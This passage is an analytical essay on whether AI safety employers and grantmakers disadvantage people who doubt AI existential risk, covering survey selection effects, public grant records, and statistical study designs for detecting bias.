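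A milder penalty leaves the range of opinion intact. Suppose 30% of applicants are doubters, and they have half the chance of being hired that other applicants have. They will make up about 18% of the people hired, and a survey will still find risk estimates at every level from near zero to near certainty. No one could tell from the survey that doubters were underrepresented without knowing how many had applied.

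Two imaginary employers show how completely a staff survey can hide this. Each receives 1,000 applications and hires 100 people.

| | Doubters | Moderates | Worried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pool A: applicants | 200 | 500 | 300 |
| Pool A: chance of being hired | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Pool A: staff | 20 | 50 | 30 |
| Pool B: applicants | 400 | 400 | 200 |
| Pool B: chance of being hired | 5% | 12.5% | 15% |
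| Pool B: staff | 20 | 50 | 30 |

The first employer ignores applicants' beliefs, while the second is three times as likely to hire a worried applicant as a doubter. Yet their staff have the same distribution of risk estimates, including the same median and range, so even a perfect survey that every employee answered would give the same result for both. A third employer might favour doubters. If it hired 20% of 100 doubters, 10% of 500 moderates and 10% of 300 worried applicants, its staff would also have that distribution.

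Open Philanthropy's contest judges had estimates ranging from about 5% to about 50%. This is good evidence that the organisation had no rule requiring a high p(doom), but it doesn't show whether a candidate with a 5% estimate had a harder time getting the job.

### Doubters who never apply

Some of the difference between safety staff and other AI researchers must arise before any employer sees an application. A public event at Harvard University on existential risk from AI suggests how strong this self-selection can be. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports a survey of the audience before the event, which used a question adapted from the 2023 survey of AI researchers. The median answer was in the 40–60% band and the mean was 50.5%. No one had screened the audience for their beliefs. The question differed slightly from the original and was asked two years later,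 after rapid AI progress, but much of the gap between the audience and the researchers probably came from who decided to attend.

A commenter on the 2026 survey of safety leaders pointed out that doubters who work in AI ethics are unlikely to attend a summit on existential security. These doubters will not appear in a survey of safety staff, even if safety employers would have hired them.

However, few people who doubt AI doom may apply for safety jobs because they expect to be rejected. An employer could then hire doubters and worried applicants at equal rates even though its reputation keeps most doubters from applying.

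### Staff who change their minds

The formula describes people on the day they are hired, but they answer surveys months or years later. Suppose an employer accepts only people who put the risk above 10%, and hires 100 of them. If 4% of those still above 10% fall below it each year, and nobody moves the other way, about 18 of the 100 will be below 10% after five years. A survey would then find many low estimates even though the employer had applied a strict belief test to every hire. So low estimates in a survey are evidence against a strict test only if people already held them when they were hired.

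Some evidence suggests that safety researchers do change their minds. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett asked about a scenario in which a single AI system quickly becomes powerful enough to dominate the world, and 69% of respondents said they thought it less likely than they had in their first year in the field. They may still have been just as worried overall, because many may have decided that some other disaster would come first, and they were relying on memory. But the result suggests that a survey in their first year would have found noticeably different fears among safety researchers.

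Opinions can move towards alarm too. A new employee who starts out doubtful may hear better arguments, see worrying experimental results or adopt their colleagues' opinions. Only the first two are good reasons to change one's mind, but a later survey would record the same number in each case. Short arguments alone do not seem to have much effect. Field gave participants one of four short readings, three of them warnings about technology, and found no clear change in their opinions afterwards, though several years in a job could affect someone far more than a five-minute reading.

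### People who leave or do not answer

A staff survey misses people who have left. After Mechanize's founders left Epoch AI, a survey of its remaining staff would probably have found a more worried group, though there is no sign that anyone was dismissed for their opinions. Worried people leave too. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) describes an Anthropic researcher's warning after a colleague resigned over similar concerns. If the most sceptical and the most alarmed both leave, the remaining staff will look more moderate than the people originally hired. Bensinger partly avoided this problem by including people who had recently left OpenAI.

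Others stay but decline to answer the survey. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was one of about 20,000 researchers invited to the 2023 survey. He read the questions and declined because he thought many of them took an "AI-doomer" perspective, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. If many sceptics react as he did, the published median risk estimates are too high.

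Müller and Bostrom tried to measure whether sceptics were staying silent in a survey they ran between 2012 and 2014. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) quotes one invited expert who "wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire". The researchers picked 28 people who had not replied, pressed them by personal email, and got three more answers. All three expected human-level AI earlier than the average of those who had already answered. This gave no support to the idea that sceptics were staying silent, but three people are too few to settle the matter, and the 25 who still did not reply may have been the sceptics. The researchers also compared only when people expected human-level AI, not how dangerous they thought it would be.

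A high response rate limits how much the people who didn't reply could change a survey's result. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett invited 135 people, and 75 replied. If all 75 answered the question about overall risk, at least 38 of them gave 10% or less. That is at least 28% of those invited, even if the other 60 would all have given higher numbers. If all 60 would have given 10% or less, the share could be 73% or more. Outsiders cannot calculate these limits for the 2026 survey of safety leaders, because the organisers did not publish how many people they asked. Some guests may also have answered but refused to let the organisers publish their answers.

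Small disadvantages at each stage can add up to a large one. Suppose doubters are 20% less likely than worried people to apply, 20% less likely to be hired if they do, 20% less likely to stay and 20% less likely to answer a survey. The ratio of doubters to worried people would then fall to about 41% of its original level (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). Blaming the employer for the whole difference would greatly exaggerate its bias, since hiring caused only one of the four reductions.

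### Questions that measure different things

The medians for safety staff rose from 10% in 2020 to 20% and 30% in 2021 and 25% in 2026. Much of the rise may come from differences in wording and samples rather than from the field growing more alarmed or more closed to doubters. Bensinger's questions counted good futures that fell far short of what was possible, and someone might think such a future likely without expecting a disaster. One respondent said their answer would have been lower if the question had covered only terrible outcomes. In 2026, several people distinguished extinction from disempowerment. One put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance that humans would permanently lose power, and added that such a future might not be bad.

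The answer options may also have affected the results. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett offered a list that started at 0.0001% and included fourteen options below 10% but only two above 90%. Bensinger thought participants would take this as a sign that low answers were normal. His own survey had the opposite problem, since participants knew it came from someone at MIRI who was very worried. In *Existential risk from AI survey results*, a forum discussion of his findings, one commenter considered whether people give lower estimates in public than in anonymous surveys, but noted that earlier anonymous surveys had produced lower figures than Bensinger's. If people do lower their estimates in public, both the worried and the doubters are under pressure.

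The mix of organisations made a large difference to the results. The median answer to the second question was 70% among Bensinger's respondents from MIRI and 26% among those from the other named organisations. MIRI staff made up about 19% of the respondents who named an employer, compared with 2% in the survey by Clarke, Carlier and Schuett. Replacing a few people in a sample of 44 can therefore look like a change in the whole field's opinions.

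Even the same people can seem relaxed or alarmed depending on which event they are asked about. The Forecasting Research Institute panel's median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage, far above its figures for a global catastrophe. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a survey that let AI researchers name their worries in their own words. Only 3% were most worried about existential risk, and it was not among the ten most common concerns. This is consistent with the median of 5% in the 2023 survey, because a person can think extinction possible and still worry more about surveillance or lost jobs. But a funder could use either result to argue that its own opinions were ordinary or extreme.

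### Records that would reveal a penalty

The most useful record would be each applicant's estimate of the risk at the time of application. Employers would ask every applicant to estimate the probability of the same event by the same date, and keep the answers of those they rejected as well as those they hired. They could then calculate h(p) directly by dividing the number hired by the number who applied within each band of estimates. In the two-pool example, this record would show that the second employer hired 20 of its 400 doubters and 30 of its 200 worried applicants, a difference very unlikely to arise by chance.

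Detecting smaller penalties would require more data. If an employer hired 8% of 400 doubters and 10% of 200 worried applicants, the difference could easily be luck. Several employers would have to pool their records, which would also make it harder to identify individuals.

Applicants would have little reason to give honest risk estimates if their interviewers could see the answers. An outside researcher could collect the estimates and promise to release only totals, and only after the employers had made their hiring decisions. The researcher would also need scores from anonymous work samples, because a lower hiring rate for doubters could reflect weaker applications.

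To find out what happens after hiring, the researcher could ask staff the same question every year and again when they leave. The Harvard study used a similar method on a small scale, asking for estimates before and after a single event. Several years of answers would distinguish people who arrived worried from those who became worried at work, and would show whether staff whose estimates fell were more likely to leave.

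Employers' records would still miss people who never applied. Training programmes know many researchers who are qualified for safety jobs, so a programme such as MATS could record its fellows' risk estimates on arrival and later ask which jobs they had applied for, which they had avoided, and why. That sample would still leave out sceptics who never wanted to join a safety fellowship. To reach them, someone would have to survey machine learning researchers in general and ask whether they had considered a safety job and whether they thought their opinions would count against them.

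## What public grant records can and cannot show

AI safety funders publish most of their grants, so anyone can find out which doubters received money and how much. But finding out whether funders treat doubters worse than other applicants also requires knowing which applicants they rejected, and hardly any funder publishes that.

### What each record contains

| Record | What it lists | Refused applicants |
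|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving's databases | Recipient, amount and date of most grants | None |
| SFF's recommendation lists | Recipient and the amount each panel recommended | Some near misses, in a separate list |
| Long-Term Future Fund's database and reports | Recipient, amount and a short summary, with reasons for some grants | Generally none |
| Manifund's website | Proposals, comments and money raised | Proposals that raised nothing |
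| US tax filings | Grants paid by foundations and charities | None |

Coefficient Giving has a grant database for each of its funds. According to its page *Our Process for Publishing Grants*, the databases contain "the vast majority" of its grants, and most entries appear within a few months of the award. Some entries combine several similar grants. From 2012 to mid-2025, the organisation also wrote a brief page about most grantees' work, but it no longer does.

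Those pages had already become less informative. Until September 2016, Open Philanthropy, as it was then called, generally explained each grant in depth. After that it did so only for some grants, according to its *Why we don’t write in detail about every grant*. Robin Hanson's grant came three months before the change, which is probably why outsiders can read what the staff thought of his scenario and what worried them about it. Epoch AI has received far more money with far less explanation. Good Ventures describes the purpose of one $4.1 million award as "research on the trajectory and impact of AI", which doesn't show whether Open Philanthropy's staff had discussed the sceptics who worked at Epoch.

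The Survival and Flourishing Fund's (SFF's) grant lists show more about disagreement among its evaluators. In 2025 its main panel recommended $12,000 for a research group called PIBBSS, while its freedom panel recommended $1,002,000. But SFF doesn't publish either panel's reasons, and it describes the purpose of almost every grant as "general support". Recipients may also never get some of the money in SFF's totals, because about $9.7 million (28%) of the $34.3 million it recommended that year was in matching pledges, which it pays only if other donors give too.

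The Long-Term Future Fund was more likely to fund a lone sceptic who wanted a few months' pay. It made more than 820 grants between 2017 and 2026, totalling just under $35 million, or about $43,000 each. Its managers used to explain many of their decisions in public reports, but found this slow and came to rely more on a database of short summaries. They have stepped back and are closing the fund, as they announced in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*. Its successor, the Transformative AI Fund, will publish quarterly reports with totals by subject and size and descriptions of some representative grants. The plan EA Funds announced doesn't mention rejected applicants.

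Tax filings are a useful check on what funders choose to publish. American private foundations must list the grants they pay in an annual return that anyone can read, and public charities must list most grants above $5,000 to other American organisations. But a foundation that pays a grant in January 2025 can, with the usual extension, wait until November 2026 to file the return.

The returns also often don't show whose money it was. A donor can give to a charity that runs donor-advised funds and later recommend where the money should go. The charity's return then names the recipient but not the donor. Epoch AI lists three such gifts, from Jaan Tallinn, Likith Govindaiah and Carl Shulman, totaling $1.1 million. According to its *Public Frequently Asked Questions Institutions*, Coefficient Giving also pays some grants through two large sponsors of these funds, the Silicon Valley Community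 Foundation and National Philanthropic Trust. Someone who searched only Good Ventures' returns could therefore miss grants that Coefficient Giving recommended.

### Missing names and conflicting dates

Open Philanthropy's *Our process for publishing grant pages* gives three reasons for keeping a grant private. Some grantees live under governments that have targeted charity workers, some work on political issues where publicity would help their opponents, and some ask for privacy. A sceptic who didn't want colleagues to know about funding from donors worried about AI might well ask for privacy too.

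It probably matters more that Open Philanthropy stopped naming most individual grant recipients in 2023 and removed some names from older pages. It still published the amount and subject of grants, but outsiders can't look up the opinions of an unnamed recipient. Counts of funded doubters will therefore tend to include people at well-known organisations but miss people who work alone, who may depend most on a single grant.

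Public records can disagree about when a grant was made. Epoch AI lists $4,132,488 from Coefficient Giving under April 2024, but Good Ventures dates the same award to February 2025. The date matters because Epoch's director, Jaime Sevilla, publicly called slowing AI a mistake in January 2025. A grant made a few weeks after that statement is better evidence that the funder tolerated his opinion than one made nine months before it. The later date is probably right, because Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, the funder's own list of grants, calls the award "General Support (2025)".

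The later date also makes Epoch's eighteen-month wait for its October 2026 grant look less unusual. If Epoch received no general support between April 2023 and February 2025, it had already waited twenty-two months once. A critic who used Epoch's dates could mistake an ordinary interval for a sign of the funder's displeasure.

Smaller discrepancies are common. Longterm Wiki dates two gifts to Epoch, of $600,000 and $200,000, to 2024, but they look like gifts that Epoch lists under January 2025. In a discussion of *EA Funds a simple analysis of grants*, a reader who had used the same public database reported totals slightly different from the analyst's. Money can also be counted twice. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* lists $21.3 million for the second half of 2023, which includes $9.6 million organised by Lightspeed Grants, so anyone who added Lightspeed's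 grants to SFF's total would count that $9.6 million again.

### Where refused applicants do appear

Manifund comes closest to publishing its refusals, because applicants post their proposals in public. One proposal that had raised $0 was to send a Nigerian team to a mathematics competition for girls. An outsider could compare sceptics who raised money on Manifund, like David Thorstad, with sceptics who raised none. But a proposal at $0 hasn't necessarily been refused, since it may be new or the applicant may have found money elsewhere. Sceptics who fear for their reputation are also unlikely to ask for money in public.

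The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) names some applicants that narrowly missed funding so that other donors can consider them. *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) lists the grants that SFF's evaluators would have made in a simulation with another $5 million or $15 million to spend. The list includes groups missing from SFF's main announcement. For example, the International Association for Safe and Ethical Artificial Intelligence would have received $360,000 with the extra $5 million and $510,000 with the extra $15 million. The list leaves out applicants that would still have received nothing or only a small sum.

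Other exceptions are rarer. According to Scene Wiki's *Long-Term Future Fund*, the blog Astral Codex Ten planned to put projects that its grants programme hadn't funded on an "impact market", where people could buy shares in them. Applicants can also disclose that they were turned down, as Jason Green-Lowe did for the Center for AI Policy, but those who do may not be typical.

Some funders publish success rates, but these depend heavily on the stage at which they start counting. Coefficient Giving says that more than 99.5% of the grants it conditionally approves eventually receive funding, but by that stage staff have already rejected the applicants they didn't want to fund. Its science and global health fund has funded about 1–2% of unsolicited proposals, according to a notice reproduced in Granted AI's *1,000+ Opportunities*. That fund doesn't cover AI safety, and no similar figure has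 been found for Coefficient Giving's AI grants.

Figures from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) are easy to misread in the same way. SFF says an application normally has to win an early "speculation grant" before the evaluators will consider it. Over 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had received one, but that figure leaves out nearly everyone who failed at that stage, so it isn't the share of all applicants who got money. Tallinn or an SFF adviser picks the people who award speculation grants, some of whom are anonymous.

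Some grants have no application success rate to calculate. SFF's Initiative Committee makes grants without receiving applications, and Coefficient Giving's AI staff increasingly decide what they want and recruit someone to do it. Even if staff funded nineteen of the twenty people they approached, doubters could be at a disadvantage because nobody thought to approach them.

### Why the number of applicants matters

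Suppose a funder receives 1,000 applications and makes 100 grants, five of them to doubters. Its database would show that doubters got 5% of the grants. Depending on how many doubters applied, that share is consistent with equal treatment, a severe penalty against doubters or a preference for them.

| Doubters who applied | Doubters' success rate | Everyone else's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 5 of 25 (20%) | 95 of 975 (9.7%) |
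| 50 | 5 of 50 (10%) | 95 of 950 (10%) |
| 125 | 5 of 125 (4%) | 95 of 875 (10.9%) |

As with the surveys of safety staff, readers can't separate the funder's choices from the applicants' by looking at the outcome alone. Publishing the total number of applications wouldn't solve this, because all three rows have the same total. The funder would also have to reveal how many applicants were doubters, which it may not know.

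Luck can also produce gaps when the numbers are this small. A fair funder that gave each of 50 doubters a 10% chance would fund exactly three of them about 14% of the time and exactly seven about 11% of the time. A gap as large as the one in the bottom row would arise by chance only about 2% of the time. The apparent preference for doubters in the top row is much weaker evidence because it rests on 25 people.

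Even an unlikely gap wouldn't prove bias, since the doubters may have sent weaker proposals. Suppose 25 of the 125 doubters and 475 of the other 875 applicants had strong proposals. If the funder rejected every weak proposal and funded a fifth of the strong ones, regardless of what the applicants believed, it would fund five doubters and 95 others, as in the bottom row.

Equal success rates can hide bias in the same way. Suppose only 50 doubters applied, all with strong proposals, because those with weaker ones expected to fail. Suppose also that half of the other 950 applicants had strong proposals, and that the funder supported only strong proposals. If it funded 10% of the strong doubters and 20% of the other strong applicants, both groups would have an overall success rate of 10%.

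Researchers could adjust for the quality of proposals, but only with a measure that the funder's beliefs hadn't affected. If a grantmaker worried about AI doom had given a sceptic's proposal a lower score because of its assumptions, researchers who compared only applicants with equal scores would miss that penalty.

### Whether funded doubters do better work

Another method, the outcome test, needs no information about refused applicants. The economist Gary Becker suggested it for detecting discrimination by banks. If a bank demands stronger finances from one group of borrowers, the members of that group who get loans should repay more reliably than other borrowers. Likewise, if AI safety funders demand more from doubters, the doubters they fund should on average produce better work than their other grantees.

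Some of the sceptics who have received grants, such as Hanson, are accomplished. That could be because funders hold sceptics to a higher standard than other applicants. But the same pattern could appear if funders treated everyone equally and unknown sceptics seldom applied, or if outsiders noticed only the famous recipients.

Averages can also mislead, because bias affects borderline applicants most. In the table, the funder scores proposals out of 100, and each project turns out exactly as good as its proposal's score.

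| | Lowest score that wins, doubters | Average of funded doubters | Lowest score that wins, others | Average of funded others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same bar, but several brilliant doubters | 60 | 80 | 60 | 70 |
| Higher bar for doubters, but no brilliant ones | 70 | 72 | 60 | 75 |

In the top row, the funder sets the same bar for everyone, but the funded doubters do better work on average. In the bottom row, the funder demands ten more points from doubters, but those it funds still do slightly worse work on average, which would wrongly suggest a lower bar. This can happen because the average depends on how many applicants are far above the bar as well as on where the bar is.

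A better test would compare the weakest funded doubters with the weakest funded people who weren't doubters. Grant databases don't show which grantees were nearly rejected. SFF's further-funding list is a partial substitute, because groups that got nothing but would have been funded under a slightly larger budget must have been near the cutoff. Managers at the Long-Term Future Fund scored applications, so that fund's private files could identify borderline cases more precisely.

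Someone would still have to decide what counts as good work. Citations and prizes partly measure popularity within the field, where a sceptical paper may have few admirers even if it is right. Reductions in catastrophic risk are no better, since people who disagree about the risk will disagree about the reductions. It would be fairer to have reviewers with differing views judge the rigour of finished work without knowing who wrote or funded it, though they might recognise the authors anyway.

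### How the answer depends on who counts as a doubter

How a researcher defines "doubter" can change the count of grants more than any error in the databases. These are some of Coefficient Giving's grants and prizes under progressively broader definitions.

| Who counts | Money added | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Robin Hanson and the winners of the 2023 essay contest | $0.5 million | $0.5 million |
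| Also Nora Belrose's team at EleutherAI | $2.6 million | $3.1 million |
| Also Epoch AI | $47.8 million | $51.0 million |
| Also the Forecasting Research Institute | $18.2 million | $69.2 million |

The last row's total is more than 130 times the first row's. A defender of Coefficient Giving could cite $69 million as proof of its openness. A critic could answer that Epoch mainly collects data, that its staff disagree about AI, and that the Forecasting Research Institute publishes other people's estimates. Even the first row is arguable, because some of the essay winners were quite worried about AI.

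Relabelling applicants can change a success rate just as easily. Suppose 50 doubters apply and five get grants, but a second researcher decides that two of those five are merely cautious. The doubters' success rate falls from 10% to about 6% (three of 48), while the rate for everyone else stays at about 10% (97 of 952). The researcher would also have to say which of the four kinds of doubter to include, since a funder may treat people who give low probabilities very differently from accelerationists.

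Grants are easier to sort by subject than by recipients' opinions of the risk. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* used the websites of the 89 organisations to classify the grants and found that 86% of the money went to AI. But an organisation's website seldom gives its staff's estimates of the risk. Opinions also change, so a researcher needs to know what applicants had said before the funder decided. For example, labelling all of Epoch's grants by Sevilla's remark of January 2025 would count the first grant, from June 2022, as support for a doubter because of something he said more than two and a half years later.

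### The totals behind the "Doomer Industrial Complex"

The most widely publicised use of these records is to show how much money supports fear of AI. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who studies technology and culture, has mapped hundreds of groups concerned with existential risk from AI and traced much of their money to a small circle of donors. Techdirt's *2023*, a review of the year's "AI panic", put the total at half a billion dollars, using public grant data and websites that collect them. In October 2026 Weiss-Blatt published a new map with a total of nearly $3 billion.

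Some of the increase probably reflects rapid growth in Coefficient Giving's AI safety grants, but the totals also depend on what Weiss-Blatt includes. *Test Information Space*, a collection of bookmarks, reproduces a post in which she explained that summaries giving $500 million and $883 million had left out $665 million belonging to the Future of Life Institute. Adding that money raised the totals to about $1.1 billion and $1.5 billion. Most or all of it came from a gift of cryptocurrency, which the institute received rather than paid out in grants. If the institute later grants some of it to another group on the map, a careless count would include that amount twice.

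Other critics have produced much larger figures. Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* quotes a New York Post article about a report from the Bull Moose Project, which claimed that a network of donors around Coefficient Giving had spent $5.9 billion and pledged another $37.8 billion. The spending figure must cover much more than AI safety research, since the eleven funders in the *AI safety funder bulletin* gave about $550 million in 2025.

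In November 2025, David Sacks, a venture capitalist and then the White House's AI adviser, used Weiss-Blatt's research to argue that donors had manufactured public distrust of AI. Roytburg (2025), in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*, reported his attack on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that had spent more than $1 billion. As evidence that the spending had influenced public opinion, Sacks cited a poll in which 83% of people in China, but only 39% in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms.

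The poll is weak evidence for this, because China and the United States differ in many ways besides how much AI safety donors spend in each country. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people's worries are about cheating, bias and jobs, which aren't these donors' main topics. Adelstein also thought the groups on Weiss-Blatt's map were more fragmented than she and Sacks suggested, but Weiss-Blatt maintained that the movement was "a top down one".

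Open Philanthropy told Roytburg that technology had greatly improved human life and that AI could too, though it also posed "some unprecedented risks". It said it supported nonpartisan work to manage them. The statement answers the charge that the organisation is hostile to technology, but doesn't address whether it treats doubters fairly, which Sacks hadn't asked about either.

*Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) applies the same method to the critics. Johnston collected over 10,000 posts on X and found that accounts linked to the AI industry, its political groups and the White House had promoted many of the attacks on AI safety groups in September 2026. He conceded that the safety groups are well funded and deserve scrutiny. He had searched for accounts that were already spreading the criticism, so the posts don't show what critics in general believe, and some of the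 busiest accounts had no known ties to the industry. Knowing who pays for an argument gives readers a reason to check it but doesn't tell them whether it is true.

Totals show the scale of the funding, and large sums from a few donors give researchers more reason to fear offending them. But totals don't show how those donors treat applicants who disagree, because they would be the same whether half of the recipients were doubters or none were. Open Philanthropy filed both Epoch's funding and the $150,000 debate between sceptics and worried experts under AI risk, so a count of grants under that heading would include both.

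### A study that could detect bias

A convincing study would begin before a funder made its decisions. As in the study of job applicants above, outside researchers would collect each applicant's estimate of the risk. Two people who didn't know the results would also read each applicant's earlier writing and classify the applicant using definitions of the four kinds of doubter. The researchers would publish those definitions and their planned analysis in advance, so that nobody could pick whichever definition gave the most striking result.

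Researchers who used two classifiers to identify doubters among applicants would have to check how well the classifiers agreed. If each labels 10% of applicants as doubters, they will agree on 82% of applicants by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Agreement on 90% would therefore be only 44% of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

Mistakes in labelling would also make a real penalty look smaller. Suppose 100 doubters have a 5% chance of a grant and 900 other applicants have a 10% chance. If the researchers label 90% of each group correctly, they will label 180 people as doubters, half of them wrongly. The expected success rates would be 7.5% for people labelled as doubters and 9.9% for the rest, so the apparent penalty would be about half its true size.

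The funder would next have to release data on refusals, including how far each application got and the main reason it failed. Luke Muehlhauser has said that applicants can't infer the reason from a refusal alone. With these data, researchers could check whether doubters were refused more often for "poor fit" and less often for a weak plan or a high price. Applicants would need to give permission, but SFF already asks them on its application form how widely it may share their material.

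To control for quality, the researchers could match each doubter with another applicant who had a similar record, subject and budget. They would remove names and statements about the size of the risk from both proposals, then ask reviewers from outside the field to score them. Some sceptical proposals would make no sense without their assumptions, so this method would work better for a study of computing trends than for an essay on why takeover is unlikely. The researchers could avoid this problem by submitting invented proposals that differ only in the applicant's beliefs, but grantmakers have little time to waste on fake applications, so they would have to agree in advance to receive some.

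SFF could run a simpler test with information it already has. Several evaluators judge the same applications, so it could compare how worried and less worried evaluators rate each one. Suppose both groups give ordinary applicants an average of 7 out of 10, but the less worried evaluators give doubters 6 and the worried ones give them 4. Quality can't explain the two-point difference, because everyone read the same proposals. Either the worried evaluators are harder on doubters or the others are too generous to them. The public lists aren't enough for this test, because they omit most refused applicants and give figures for whole panels instead of individual evaluators.

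The main obstacle would be numbers. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (the study's power) and no more than a 5% chance of reporting one that doesn't exist (its significance level). If p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates and p̄ is their average, the number of applicants needed in each group is about

n = [1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

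A study would need about 435 doubters and 435 other applicants to tell a 5% success rate from a 10% one. With nine other applicants for every doubter, about 260 doubters would be enough, but the total would rise to about 2,600 applications. Detecting a milder penalty, such as a success rate of 8% instead of 10%, would take about 3,200 people in each group.

A single SFF round probably wouldn't include enough doubters for a study. Several funders could pool their data, or researchers could use the Long-Term Future Fund's old files. If that fund accepted one application in ten, it received about 8,200 applications for its 820 grants. Even if only 5% came from doubters, that would be about 410 applications. The fund's closure makes such a study less awkward, but some of its former managers still make grants elsewhere and might not welcome it.

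Funders may also lack the time or the will to cooperate. Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* reports that the organisation, which evaluates grantmakers for donors, approached eight of them about evaluations in 2026 but completed fewer in this field than it had hoped. A study of bias would need more sensitive information than an ordinary evaluation. A donor who wanted such a study could make access to anonymised data on refused applications a condition of giving to a fund.
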